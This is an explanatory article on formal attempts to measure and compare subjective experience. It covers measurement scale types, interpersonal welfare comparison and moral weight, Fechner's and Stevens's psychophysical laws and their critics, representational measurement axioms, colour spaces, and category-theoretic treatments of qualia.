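# Formal frameworks for measuring and comparing subjective experience

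## What would a calculus of experience have to do?

Subjective experience is what a conscious creature undergoes from its own point of view, such as the taste of liquorice, an itch, boredom or grief. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists, philosophers, neuroscientists and logicians have tried to formalise it. Some have built scales for the strength of a sensation. Others have built mathematical spaces in which each point stands for a colour or a smell, and a few have proposed equations that calculate an amount of consciousness from a description of a physical system. Economists and animal welfare researchers want numbers for how good or bad a life feels, so that they can add up gains and losses across different beings. These projects rarely share a vocabulary, and their standards for success differ considerably.

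These frameworks all concern phenomenal consciousness. A creature has it when there is something it is like, for that creature, to be in some state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives the example of staring at a bright turquoise patch in a paint shop, which feels different from staring at a dull brown one. The felt qualities that make up the difference are called qualia (singular "quale"). Some philosophers reserve that word for a much more contentious kind of property, one that is non-physical, beyond description and impossible for the person who has it to be wrong about. Many who say that qualia do not exist are denying only that there are properties of this stricter kind. A formal theory of experience can start from the broad sense, which hardly anyone disputes.

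For any experience, one can ask what it is like, how much of it there is, and how good or bad it feels to its subject, which is called its valence. A toothache may throb or stab, which is a matter of quality, and its valence is negative. "How much" can mean the strength of one sensation or the total quantity of consciousness present, which people usually suppose is greater in someone wide awake than in someone nearly asleep. Integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects inside a physical system, proposes a number for the total quantity, written Φ. A number for one of these properties is not enough to determine the others, because they can vary separately. A person staring at a white wall may be fully awake and feel neither good nor bad, while a half-asleep person with mild nausea feels bad and is conscious of little else.

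### Two senses of "calculus"

In logic, a calculus is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The propositional calculus, the standard example, determines which sentences follow from which but does not produce quantities. In ordinary mathematical use, a calculus is a procedure for calculating quantities. Moral philosophers borrow this second sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, for example, refers to factoring the intensity and duration of someone's pleasure or pain into the calculus that determines which action does the most good.

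The distinction between the two senses matters because people can answer the same question in different senses. In May 2019, Thrift (2019) asked "Is there a calculus of experience?" on the Everything List, a mailing list that Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, had opened for discussion of the idea that all possible universes exist. Thrift also asked whether there was a semantics of qualia. The logician Bruno Marchal answered yes in the deductive sense, pointing to a family of modal logics (formal systems for reasoning about notions such as necessity, knowledge and proof). Marchal could be right about these logics even if they gave no way to work out whether one person's toothache was worse than another's.

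### Four tasks

Someone who asks for a calculus of experience might want any of four things from it. They get harder in this order:

1. Describe the structure of an experience, for instance by stating that orange looks more like red than like blue.
2. Measure an amount within one subject: this person's headache is worse today than yesterday, perhaps by some definite amount.
3. Compare amounts between subjects: this person's headache is worse than that person's, or than the pain of a hen with a broken bone.
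4. Turn the comparison into moral weight, that is, into a figure for how much the hen's pain should count against the person's when nobody can relieve both.

Description comes first because people can describe how experiences relate to each other even where the experiences themselves seem impossible to put into words. Two people can agree that orange lies between red and yellow without settling whether red looks the same to both. *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (Kleiner, 2020) builds a formal framework on this fact. Its basic object is an "experience space", whose points are labels that a subject gives to aspects of their own experience. The space gets its mathematical structure from the relations the subject can communicate. Using labels is cautious because it does not require that anyone else can tell which experience a label refers to.

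Philosophers have long disputed whether such a description captures what an experience is like or only its structure. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. On one reading, she also knows how the colours resemble and differ from one another, and still learns something when she first sees a rose. Some physicalists reply that she gains an ability, others that she gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. Researchers can draw up a colour space without settling this dispute, but the answer affects how much a finished colour space would tell someone who had never seen colour.

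Even a very good description of experience can contain no amounts. We can know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing whether the step from red to orange is as large as the step from orange to yellow. To get from order to amount, a researcher also needs a way for subjects to judge that two differences are equal, or that one sensation is twice as strong as another, and has to show that those judgements are consistent with one another.

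Suppose the procedure works, and a man and his neighbour can each grade all their own headaches. Neither has felt the other's, and nothing in the two sets of grades shows how they line up. Kleiner calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if no reasonable method exists for identifying it across the subjects of an experiment, and argues that anything private or ineffable is non-collatable. Better grading by each neighbour would not link the two scales. The link has to come from something else, such as shared anatomy, behaviour, or a theory of what produces pain.

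### What the numbers allow

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether anyone could measure human sensation. After seven years it ended in disagreement, mostly over what "measurement" means. To resolve the dispute, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed that measurement is any assignment of numerals to things according to rules, and that the useful question is which kind of scale the rules produce. Scales differ in how their numbers can be changed without making the scale unfit for its purpose, and the more ways the numbers can be changed, the less they mean.

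Nominal scales are at the bottom and use numerals as names, like the numbers on footballers' shirts. An ordinal scale represents only order, so it stays valid under any transformation that preserves order, such as squaring positive numbers, doubling them, or stretching one part of the scale and compressing another. The usual example is the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which.

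Averages on an ordinal scale can mislead. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) shows this with two groups of minerals. One group has hardness 2, 3 and 4, and the other 3, 3 and 3, so both average 3. Replacing every number $x$ by $2^x$ is allowed because it keeps the order. The first group then becomes 4, 8 and 16, with an average of about 9.3, while the second averages 8, so the tie depended on the choice of numbers. The same problem arises with headaches graded from 1 to 10. Whether a week of 2, 3 and 4 was on average as bad as a week of 3, 3 and 3 depends on how far apart the steps are, which an ordinal scale doesn't specify.

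An interval scale also fixes the relative sizes of differences. Its permitted transformations have the form $x' = ax + b$ with $a$ positive, so the unit and the zero are both conventions. Temperature in Celsius is the standard example. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and after conversion to Fahrenheit (50, 68 and 86) the steps are still equal, at 18 degrees each. Conversion does not preserve ratios, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that this is because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. On the Kelvin scale, where zero does mark that absence, 20°C is about 3.5 per cent hotter than 10°C.

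Kelvin temperatures and lengths are measured on ratio scales, which have a true zero and can be rescaled only by multiplying by a positive constant, $x' = ax$. So a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

A conclusion is safe only if it stays true under every transformation the scale permits. This rule determines what a person can say about his own pain. "Worse than yesterday" needs an ordinal scale. "The tablet helped more than the nap" compares two differences, so an interval scale is enough if the two reliefs began from different levels of pain. "Twice as bad" needs a ratio scale, on which zero means no pain.

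Real ratings may fall between these types, and Larroulet Philippi objects to the standard scheme on that ground. A researcher may know that the steps of a scale are unequal but that every step is less than three times as large as any other. That is more than an ordinal scale provides and less than an interval scale requires. For example, if one pair of headaches is graded 2 and 6 and another is graded 3 and 3, the order alone does not show which pair is worse on average, because the step from 2 to 3 might be larger than the three steps from 3 to 6 combined. If the researcher knows the limit on step sizes, each of those three steps must be more than a third the size of the step from 2 to 3, so together they are larger and the first pair is worse. Partial knowledge of the spacing can therefore justify a comparison that the textbook rule forbids, although someone has to supply that knowledge.

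All this concerns one subject. With two, there is the added question of whether the permitted changes have to be the same for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the options for welfare, writing $W_i$ for the welfare of individual $i$:

| Changes that lose no information | What one can then say about two beings |
|---|---|
| Any order-preserving change, different for each: $\varphi_i(W_i)$ | Nothing about who is better off or gains more |
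| A separate unit and zero for each: $a_iW_i + b_i$ | Still nothing of that kind |
| One order-preserving change for all: $\varphi(W_i)$ | Which is better off |
| One unit, separate zeros: $aW_i + b_i$ | Whose gain is larger, and by what factor |
| One unit, one movable zero: $aW_i + b$ | Which is better off, and whose gain is larger |
| One unit, one fixed zero: $aW_i$ | All of these, and ratios between levels of welfare |

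Suppose a change of policy moves Ann from 3 to 5 and Ben from 5 to 4. The total rises from 8 to 9, so the change looks like an improvement. But if Ben's unit is independent of Ann's, we can just as well multiply his numbers by three. His loss is then 3 against her gain of 2, the total falls from 18 to 17, and the change looks like a mistake. Adding a hundred to all Ben's numbers doesn't affect the comparison, since the hundred appears in the total both before and after. Sums across subjects therefore need a common unit but not a common zero, at least when the same individuals exist either way. If the policy also brings new beings into existence, their zeros no longer cancel, and the sum needs a common zero too. Policies on farmed animals often raise this problem because they change how many animals live.

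Ratios between people's levels always require a shared unit and a shared zero point. If Ben is at 10 and Ann is at 5, he seems twice as well off, but adding 10 to everyone's level makes the figures 20 and 15, and the ratio drops to 4 to 3. A ratio between two gains requires less, because adding the same amount to every level doesn't change the gains.

Even a ratio scale for each subject would therefore not let us compare experiences between subjects. Ann and Ben might each have a true zero, at which nothing hurts, and each correctly judge one burn to be twice as bad as another. They would share a zero but lack a common unit, so adding their pains together would be meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that comparisons are harder to justify if welfare consists in how life feels, which only the subject can experience, than if it consists in satisfied desires or objective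 goods.

### From comparison to moral weight

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. A dog has moral status if there is some reason, for the dog's own sake, not to hurt it, regardless of the effect on its owner. Moral weight is how much a being's welfare, or a unit of it, counts relative to another's. Even a complete comparison of feelings would not determine moral status or moral weight without some moral premise.

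One candidate premise is that equal feelings count equally or, as Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* puts it, that a unit of pain at a given intensity should count the same whoever has it. Anyone who accepts this can move almost directly from comparing feelings to assigning moral weights. The remaining factual question is how intense the feelings of different species can be. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* takes a similar approach. Under its stated assumptions, an animal's moral weight is its capacity for welfare, which is its lifespan multiplied by its welfare range, the difference between the best and worst momentary welfare it can have. The weights depend heavily on these assumptions, so a reader who rejects them can accept every measurement and still reject the weights.

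Many moral philosophers reject them. On non-utilitarian views, a being with moral status gives others reasons that come before any calculation of the best outcome and may conflict with it. Many who hold such views think that killing a young person and killing an old one are equally wrong, other things equal, even though the young person loses far more. On their view, the wrong does not grow with the welfare at stake. A stronger reason to save one being also doesn't prove that it has higher moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there may be a much stronger reason to save a person's life than a rabbit's, but the two could still have the same moral status if the reason is stronger only because the person loses more by dying, as some philosophers hold.

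*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* observes that the properties philosophers usually cite as the basis of moral status, such as sentience or sophisticated cognition, come in degrees, so a theory has to justify both its choice of property and how much of that property is enough. Even if researchers established, on a ratio scale with a common unit, that a bee has a hundredth of a person's sentience, it would still take a moral argument to decide whether a hundredth is enough.

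## Can one person's sensations be measured?

Immanuel Kant thought psychology could never become a science in the full sense. He argued in *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786) that a study of nature contains only as much real science as it contains mathematics, and that mathematics does not apply to inner sense, a person's awareness of their own mental states. His reason was that mental states follow one another in time, which has only one dimension, so mathematics could describe very little about them. He also thought nobody can separate thoughts and recombine them at will, as a chemist does with substances, and that observing a mental state changes it.

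Kant accepted that sensations have degrees. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he suggested that the degree of the sensation of sunlight could be composed of about 200,000 illuminations by the moon. Scholars therefore dispute how far he denied that mathematics applies to inner sense, and Kraus argues that the mathematical principles of Kant's philosophy do apply to it.

Johann Friedrich Herbart, who later held Kant's chair at Königsberg, thought the denial rested on a mistake about the order in which scientists work. His *Possibility and Necessity of Applying Mathematics in Psychology* points out that Kepler and Newton tried hypothetical laws, calculated what would follow, and only then compared the results with observation. A psychologist could do the same with the strength of each idea in the mind and how strongly any two ideas oppose each other.

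In Herbart's system, two fully opposed ideas with strengths $a \ge b$ suppress each other by a total of $b$, and the weaker idea bears more of the loss. It keeps $b^2/(a+b)$, which is always above zero. A third idea, weaker than both, drops out of consciousness if its strength is below $b\sqrt{a/(a+b)}$. So two ideas of strength 1 push out any third idea weaker than about 0.71. This let Herbart explain why most of what we know is out of mind at any moment, and why a waking mind never shrinks to a single idea. But he had no way to measure an idea's strength, so nobody could test the 0.71 threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Herbart calls his mathematics of the mind a dead end, but one that encouraged Gustav Fechner.

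### Fechner's law

Fechner, a physicist in Leipzig, proposed a unit. He took it from experiments by the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber, who had asked how much heavier a weight must be before a person notices. Weber found that the answer was a fraction of the starting weight, about one fortieth when people lifted the weights by hand. Someone who can just tell 41 grams from 40 needs 410 to notice a change from 400. If $I$ is the intensity of the stimulus and $\Delta I$ the just noticeable change, then

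$$\frac{\Delta I}{I} = k.$$

This is Weber's law, and it concerns only what people can tell apart. In his *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860), Fechner added two assumptions about sensation itself: every just noticeable difference is the same amount of sensation, and a sensation is the sum of all such differences between it and the threshold, the faintest stimulus anyone can detect. Call the threshold intensity $I_0$. Each step multiplies the stimulus by $1+k$, so after $n$ steps it is $I_0(1+k)^n$. Solving for $n$ gives the size of the sensation:

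$$n = \frac{\ln(I/I_0)}{\ln(1+k)}.$$

Suppose $k$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 10 units. The steps fall at 11, 12.1, 13.31 and so on.

| Intensity of stimulus | Steps above threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 7.3 |
| 40 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 24.2 |
| 1,000 | 48.3 |

Doubling the stimulus adds about 7.3 steps at any starting level. A stimulus of 100 units has to increase tenfold to double the sensation, and one of 1,000 units would have to increase about a hundredfold.

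Fechner also derived the logarithm with calculus, by treating the small differences as infinitely small, writing $dS = c\,dI/I$, and integrating. A just noticeable difference is not infinitely small, so this shortcut gives 6.9 steps for a doubling, while the exact count is 7.3. Critics have long accused him of faulty mathematics over this. Dzhafarov and Colonius defend him, partly because he had another derivation that doesn't use noticeable steps. Suppose the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and that felt differences add up along a series. The difference between 10 and 60 is then the difference between 10 and 20 plus the difference between 20 and 60, so the felt difference for a ratio of 6 must equal the sum of those for ratios of 2 and 3. Among continuous functions, only logarithms have this property.

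Weber's law is less universal than the derivation suggests. Arthur König and Eugen Brodhun tested light at intensities from 1 to 100,000 in their units and found a constant fraction, between 1 and 2 per cent, only from about 2,000 to 20,000. In *My own viewpoint on mental measurement (1887)*, which appeared in English in 1987, Fechner wrote that where the law fails, psychologists should discard it and use whatever relation the experiments reveal. His method could work without the logarithm, but it still required the steps to be equal.

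### The quantity objection

William James objected that a strong sensation is not made up of weaker ones in the way a metre is made up of centimetres. Our feeling of pink, he argued, is not a portion of our feeling of scarlet, and the light of an electric arc does not seem to contain the light of a candle. Psychologists call this the quantity objection. If James is right, it isn't obvious what Fechner was counting.

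James also noticed that Weber's results fit a different assumption equally well, that a small addition to a faint sensation is just as noticeable as a large addition to a strong one. Each noticeable step would then multiply the sensation by some fixed factor, say 1.05, instead of adding a unit to it. With $k = 0.1$, doubling the stimulus would multiply the sensation by about 1.43 whatever the starting point. We cannot tell from thresholds alone which assumption is right, because they show only that the subject noticed something.

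In 1882 the physiologist Johannes von Kries went further and denied that there was a fact to find. In *Ueber die Messung intensiver Grössen und über das sogenannte psychophysische Gesetz*, he argued that equality between two steps at different points on a scale of intensity has no meaning until someone sets a convention. In his view, the claim that one conversation is ten times as boring as another is neither true nor false because it has no definite meaning, unlike the claim that all the water on Earth weighs 100 kilograms, which is meaningful but false. The dispute over whether sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus would then be about words.

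Henri Bergson accepted Weber's finding but rejected what Fechner built on it. In *Time and Free Will*, he argued that when we notice a light grow brighter, one state has replaced another, and we are not aware of any interval between them that could have a size. He concluded that Fechner's equation rests on a postulate that experiments cannot check. He called this a vicious circle, because we can read an experiment as confirming the postulate only if we already treat the change as a quantity.

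Fechner's best reply was that people judge large differences to be equal without counting small ones. Long before anyone could measure starlight, astronomers had sorted stars by eye into classes of brightness, with steps that looked even. Later measurements showed that the steps were roughly equal ratios of light, as Fechner expected. Joseph Delboeuf got similar results in the laboratory by asking people to adjust a grey surface until it looked halfway between a darker one and a lighter one. With surfaces of intensity 100 and 400, the logarithmic law puts the midpoint at 200 (the geometric mean). If sensation grew in proportion to the light, the midpoint would be 250.

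Julius Merkel later repeated the experiment and found midpoints that matched neither the geometric nor the arithmetic mean, though they were closer to the arithmetic. Joseph Jastrow found that the brightness ratio between neighbouring classes of stars is not constant, and that whether it shrinks towards the fainter or the brighter end depends on how one counts. These results count against Fechner's logarithmic law, but if anything they suggest that judging a midpoint is meaningful, since a mere convention could hardly have produced results that contradict his law.

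Bergson thought that people who judge such midpoints are guessing how many remembered shades of grey lie on each side. He noted that Delboeuf's observers disagreed more as the contrasts grew. Bergson may be right about how people make these judgements, but a rough estimate can still be an estimate of something. Von Kries's objection is harder to answer. Even if everyone agreed that two contrasts look equal, we would need some reason to treat those judgements as arithmetic. Fechner thought that if the step from A to B equals the step from B to C, the step from A to C is twice as large by definition, but judgements of equality might be inconsistent with one another, so the definition alone isn't enough.

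### Stevens's power law

S. S. Stevens, whose types of scale the previous section described, thought that Fechner had asked people the wrong question. Instead of finding what they could barely tell apart, Stevens asked them how strong things seemed. In magnitude estimation, a listener hears a tone and gives it a number, perhaps 10, and then gives later tones numbers in proportion, so that one which sounds twice as loud gets 20. From dozens of such experiments he proposed in 1957 that

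$$S = aI^{\beta},$$

where $a$ depends on the choice of units and the exponent $\beta$ on the kind of sensation. As Rochester Institute of Technology's *Stevens' Power Law* explains, the law gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the slope of the line is the exponent. The exponents below come from Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents*.

| Sensation | Exponent | Doubling the stimulus multiplies the sensation by |
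|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a target in the dark | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| Loudness (sound pressure) | 0.67 | 1.59 |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Heaviness | 1.45 | 2.73 |
| Effort of squeezing | 1.7 | 3.25 |

Stevens reported a power-law exponent of about 3.5 for electric current through the fingers, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong. A logarithmic law cannot produce this result, because its curve always gets less steep as the current increases.

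The two laws conflict even where both curves flatten. Under Fechner's law, equal ratios between stimuli produce equal *differences* in sensation, whereas Stevens held that they produce equal *ratios*. Take three lights with intensities of 1, 8 and 64. Under Fechner's law, the two steps in brightness feel equally large. Under Stevens's law with an exponent of one third, the brightnesses are 1, 2 and 4, so the second step is twice as large as the first. A just noticeable difference also grows with the sensation on Stevens's scale, as James had suggested it might.

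One way to reconcile Fechner's scales with Stevens's is to say that they measure different things. According to Appalachian State University's *Steven's Power Law*, Fechner's scales track how easily people confuse two stimuli, and Stevens's track how large the stimuli appear. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether the numbers people give in magnitude estimation really are ratios.

Experiments can test whether people judge ratios and differences of sensation separately. Among sensations of size 1, 2, 3 and 5, the pair 1 and 2 has a larger ratio than the pair 3 and 5, but a smaller difference. Someone who can judge both ratios and differences should therefore rank the pairs differently depending on which they are asked for. Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues ran experiments of this kind and found that people mostly ranked the pairs in the same order under both instructions. People seem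 to compare two sensations in one way and report the result as whichever kind of number the experimenter requests. If so, Fechner's law and Stevens's may be two ways of writing down the same judgements, because exponentiation turns every difference into a ratio. Laming writes in *The Measurement of Sensation* that the argument that began with Stevens's paper has continued ever since, and he concludes that people's comparisons of sensations are little better than ordinal.

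### The Ferguson Committee

Stevens had faced the quantity objection much earlier, over a scale of loudness with a unit he called the sone. The British Association's committee on sensation, chaired by the physicist Allan Ferguson, considered the scale as one of its main examples and published its final report in 1940. Reese (1943), in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, describes that report as the climax of an attack by physicists and logicians on psychologists' methods of measurement.

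The critics drew on the work of the physicist Norman Campbell, a member of the committee. *Fundamental Measurement, Sensation Differences, and the British Controversy on Psychological Measurement, 1910–1940* describes his 1920 account of measurement as the most influential of its time. Campbell recognised two kinds of measurement. In fundamental measurement, we physically combine objects, as when two one-kilogram weights in the same pan balance a two-kilogram weight. In derived measurement, we calculate a quantity from other measured quantities, as we calculate density from mass and volume. The critics could see no way to do either with sensations. Nobody can physically combine two sensations of loudness, and there was no established law from which to calculate loudness. One member concluded that a quantitative law linking sensation to stimulus was not just false but meaningless until someone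 explained what adding sensations meant.

On the other side, the psychologist Kenneth Craik objected to defining measurement by an example as strict as length. Stevens answered that any rule for assigning numerals counts as measurement, so the sone qualified. But rules are easy to make up, and following one consistently doesn't show that a sensation of 20 sones is twice as loud as a sensation of 10.

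### Axioms and tests

A better reply came from David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), the main work of the representational theory of measurement. They began with the judgements people make, and asked what pattern these must have before numbers can represent them. For differences between sensations, the main conditions are roughly these:

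- The person can rank any two differences, and the rankings are consistent: if the first is at least as large as the second and the second at least as large as the third, the first is at least as large as the third.
- If the step from A to B matches the step from A′ to B′, and the step from B to C matches the step from B′ to C′, then the whole step from A to C matches the one from A′ to C′.
- Any larger step can be cut to match a smaller one, and a finite number of equal steps is enough to cover it.

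If the judgements satisfy these axioms exactly, a theorem guarantees that the sensations can be numbered so that larger judged differences always get larger numerical differences. A second theorem shows that any two such numberings differ only in their unit and zero, so the result is an interval scale. This approach doesn't require a bright sensation to contain dim ones. It also makes Fechner's supposed tautology testable, since a person's judgements of the parts may not match their judgements of the whole.

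People's judgments fail some tests immediately. A person may be unable to tell 10 grams from 11, or 11 from 12, but still be able to tell 10 from 12, so "feels equal" is not transitive, as equality must be. Psychologists usually handle this by using the probability that someone judges one stimulus greater than another, which fixes the theory but makes it much harder to test cleanly.

Researchers have studied loudness the most, partly because they can send a separate tone to each ear. If total loudness is the sum of a contribution from each ear, certain matches should imply others. Suppose the pair of levels $(a, x)$ sounds as loud as $(f, q)$, and $(f, p)$ sounds as loud as $(b, x)$. Adding the two equations and cancelling shows that $(a, p)$ should sound as loud as $(b, q)$. Ragnar Steingrimsson and Luce (2005) found that listeners' matches largely obeyed this rule. Gerd Gigerenzer and Gerhard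 Strube (1983) had reported violations of additivity between the ears, so the evidence favours additivity, but not uniformly.

Stevens's own method did worse. In 1996, Louis Narens worked out what must hold if people's numbers are to be taken literally. If a listener makes a tone twice as loud, and then makes the result three times as loud, they should arrive at the same tone as if they had tripled first and doubled second, or made the original six times as loud in one step. Wolfgang Ellermeier and Günther Faulhammer tested this in 2000. The order made little difference, but the single request for six times gave a different tone. This is what we would expect if a listener's "twice" were a factor of 1.7 and their "three times" a factor of 2.3. Either order would multiply the loudness by 3.91, and "six times" could be some other factor. The listeners were consistent enough to support a ratio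 scale of loudness, but not one on which "twice as loud" means a factor of 2. That undermines the exponents in the table above, which were calculated by taking people's numbers at face value.

Joel Michell, a psychologist and historian of measurement, argues that psychologists have mostly skipped this kind of work. He says that whether an attribute is a quantity is an empirical question, and that being able to put things in order doesn't answer it. On his view, the results for loudness would not justify putting numbers on nausea or grief, which would need their own experiments.

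Other philosophers are less troubled by Bergson's circle, because physics once had the same one. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, physicists had to know the temperature already, and in the early nineteenth century they could only measure it with another thermometer. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how Henri Victor Regnault made progress by building several thermometers of each type, testing whether they agreed with one another over a wide range, and rejecting the types whose thermometers disagreed. A theory of heat later gave the scale a firmer basis. Psychologists could in principle do the same with sensations, but so far their methods agree much less well. Counting noticeable steps, finding midpoints and asking for ratios can each give a different curve for the same person's hearing.

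## Can the qualities of experience be described mathematically, and matched between people?

Sounds can be ordered from soft to loud, so a psychologist can look for a scale of loudness. Hues have no such order, since green is neither more nor less than red, but people can still compare them. Most will agree that orange looks more like red than like blue. With enough comparisons of this kind, researchers can build a phenomenal space, a mathematical space whose points stand for experiences or qualities and whose relations stand for felt relations such as similarity.

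### Building a colour space

Researchers begin by showing people pairs of colours and asking how different the two look. For 93 colours there are 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. They then check whether the ratings behave like distances. If $d(a,b)$ is the rated difference between colours $a$ and $b$, it has to satisfy three conditions:

- $d(a,b)$ is zero if $a$ and $b$ look the same, and positive otherwise.
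- $d(a,b) = d(b,a)$.
- $d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c)$, so a detour through a third colour is never shorter than the direct route.

People's judgements can break any of these conditions. Someone may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, but still see that A differs from C, as happens with small differences in weight. Then $d(A,B)$ and $d(B,C)$ are zero, so the third condition requires $d(A,C)$ to be zero too, even though the person can tell A from C. Similarity also isn't always symmetric. Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea.

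The third condition fails if someone rates red and orange 2 apart, orange and yellow 2 apart, and red and yellow 5 apart. But if the ratings are only ordinal, we may add 1 to each, which gives 3, 3 and 6, and the condition holds. Adding a large enough constant makes any set of ratings meet the condition, so passing this test means little unless the spacing of the ratings is meaningful.

Finally, a computer embeds the colours, placing them as points so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. The usual technique is multidimensional scaling. Hues typically form a ring because purple resembles both red and blue, joining the two ends of the rainbow. Lightness and vividness add further dimensions. A researcher can fit almost any ratings with enough dimensions, so the informative result is a good fit in only two or three.

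### Husserl's doubt

Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology (the systematic description of experience from the first-person point of view), doubted that there could be a geometry of experiences. In *Ideas I* (1913) he contrasted geometers, who work with exact shapes and can derive the properties of every possible figure from a few axioms, with botanists, who describe leaves with words like "notched" and "lens-shaped" that are useful because they are inexact. Husserl thought the essences of experiences were inexact in the same way, so phenomenologists have to describe them rather than deduce them from axioms.

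In *Categorical AI phenomenology*, Prentner (2026) builds a mathematical model of experience and accepts that this goes beyond Husserl. He also points out that Husserl's early work on mathematics put relations and structures ahead of particular contents.

Husserl's doubt applies most strongly to exact points and distances. A botanist can still arrange leaves from least to most notched, and some kinds of mathematics don't need distances. A topology, for example, only specifies which collections of points count as regions, under rules about how regions overlap and combine. Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024), in *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, discuss the experience of looking at the night sky, where one patch can lie inside another or overlap it. We can describe this without saying how far apart any two points look. Every space with distances also has a topology, but not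 every topology comes from distances, so a researcher who uses distances is claiming more about experience and needs more evidence.

### What privacy rules out

Kleiner's general framework, which represents experiences by labels, limits the choice in another way. Kleiner defines qualia as the non-collatable aspects of experience, meaning those that nobody can identify across subjects. A scientific model can therefore refer only to the communicable relations between qualia, not to qualia directly. A label can be a button press instead of a word, so the framework can cover animals.

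Suppose a subject labels two of her colour experiences $u$ and $v$. If swapping these labels throughout would leave every communicable relation unchanged, no public fact would determine which assignment was right. A law connecting her brain to her experience should therefore hold under both assignments. Kleiner states this as the principle that non-collatability implies symmetry.

This is the same rule as for scales of measurement, except that the permitted changes are now relabellings that preserve the relations. A law about the distance between $u$ and $v$ satisfies the rule. If we can rotate the space without changing any relation, a law about the first coordinate of $u$ violates it, because the rotation changes that coordinate.

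### When does a structure belong to experience?

Even a structure that respects privacy may belong only to our description, not to experience itself. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) found in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?* that earlier proposals relied on a weak test, which counted a structure as a structure of experience if its elements corresponded to aspects of experience and its axioms held. For example, we can take any set of colours and declare every collection of them a region, which satisfies the axioms of a topology. We can also split the set into two arbitrary halves and declare that the only regions are the halves, the whole and the empty set, which satisfies the axioms too. These two topologies are incompatible, and we constructed both without examining how anyone experiences the colours. Distances have a similar problem, because if $d$ passes the test, so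 does $2d$.

Kleiner and Ludwig's replacement uses variations. A variation is a change from one experience to another, together with a specification of which aspect of the first becomes which aspect of the second. A structure belongs to experience if, for each of its relations, some felt aspect changes under exactly the variations that do not preserve the relation.

Kleiner and Ludwig's main example uses a reference colour chip, whose colour never changes, and two other chips with colours $b_1$ and $b_2$. Suppose $b_1$ looks less like the reference than $b_2$ does, and write this as $b_1 < b_2$. The viewer experiences one colour as less similar to the reference than the other. If we swap the two colours, neither the relation nor the felt comparison holds in the original direction. If we replace them with two new colours $b_3$ and $b_4$ where $b_3 < b_4$, both still hold. The relation and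 the felt comparison hold or fail together under every variation, so the ordering passes the test. They assume that the ordering is transitive, but say that only experiments can establish this.

They also argue that the regions of the visual field form a topology that passes. The argument depends on a disputed claim by Tim Bayne and David Chalmers that when someone has several experiences at once, there is also something it is like to have them together. It also depends on introspection, because overlaps and combinations of regions must seem like regions too.

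The new test is much harder for numerical distances to pass. If one scale puts red and orange 0.3 apart and another puts them 0.6 apart, each scale would need a felt aspect of its own, and it is hard to think of a feeling that would fit one and not the other. So there is a good case that the order of similarities is part of colour experience, but the exact numbers on a colour map are probably just a feature of the map.

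### Defining a quality by its relations

Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his colleagues make the bolder proposal that a quality's relations to all other qualities characterise it completely. They take this idea from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the connections between them. A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and another from B to C always combine into an arrow from A to C, and every object has an arrow to itself that changes nothing when combined with another arrow.

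In category theory, the Yoneda lemma implies that if two objects receive the same arrows from every object, in a way that respects how arrows combine, then they are equivalent within that category. For example, a row of greys forms a category if an arrow runs from one grey to another whenever the first is at least as dark as the second. Each grey receives arrows from itself and from every darker grey. If two greys receive arrows from exactly the same greys, they must also receive arrows from each other, so they are equally dark.

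Similarities don't always combine, because A can resemble B and B can resemble C when A and C look quite different. In 2022 Tsuchiya, Steven Phillips and Hayato Saigo addressed this by using numbers as arrows. The number from A to B is the felt difference between them, and the rule for combining arrows becomes the rule that the difference from A to C can't exceed the difference from A to B plus the difference from B to C. The number from A to B can differ from the number from B to A, so their version can represent Tversky's asymmetries.

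The theorem has a one-line proof in this setting. Suppose A and B have the same distance from every quality, including A and B themselves. A's distance from itself is zero, so B's distance from A is also zero, and they don't differ.

This proof shows that no two distinguishable qualities in one person's experience have the same full list of distances. But each distance is to a particular quality in that same person's experience. My list for red, for example, includes a short distance to my orange and a long one to my green. To check whether your red has the same list, I would first have to know which of your qualities corresponds to my orange, and that is the kind of match we are trying to establish.

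Phillips and Tsuchiya use category theory for a more general purpose. They reorganise the five axioms about experience in integrated information theory (IIT) using universal properties, under the slogan that consciousness is a universal property. A universal property identifies an object by a condition that only it can meet. For example, the overlap of two patches of sky is the patch inside both that contains every other patch inside both. This approach makes the relations between the axioms more precise, but it doesn't separate experience from anything else, because universal properties occur throughout mathematics. Phillips and Tsuchiya give the example of zero, which has a universal property as the smallest natural number.

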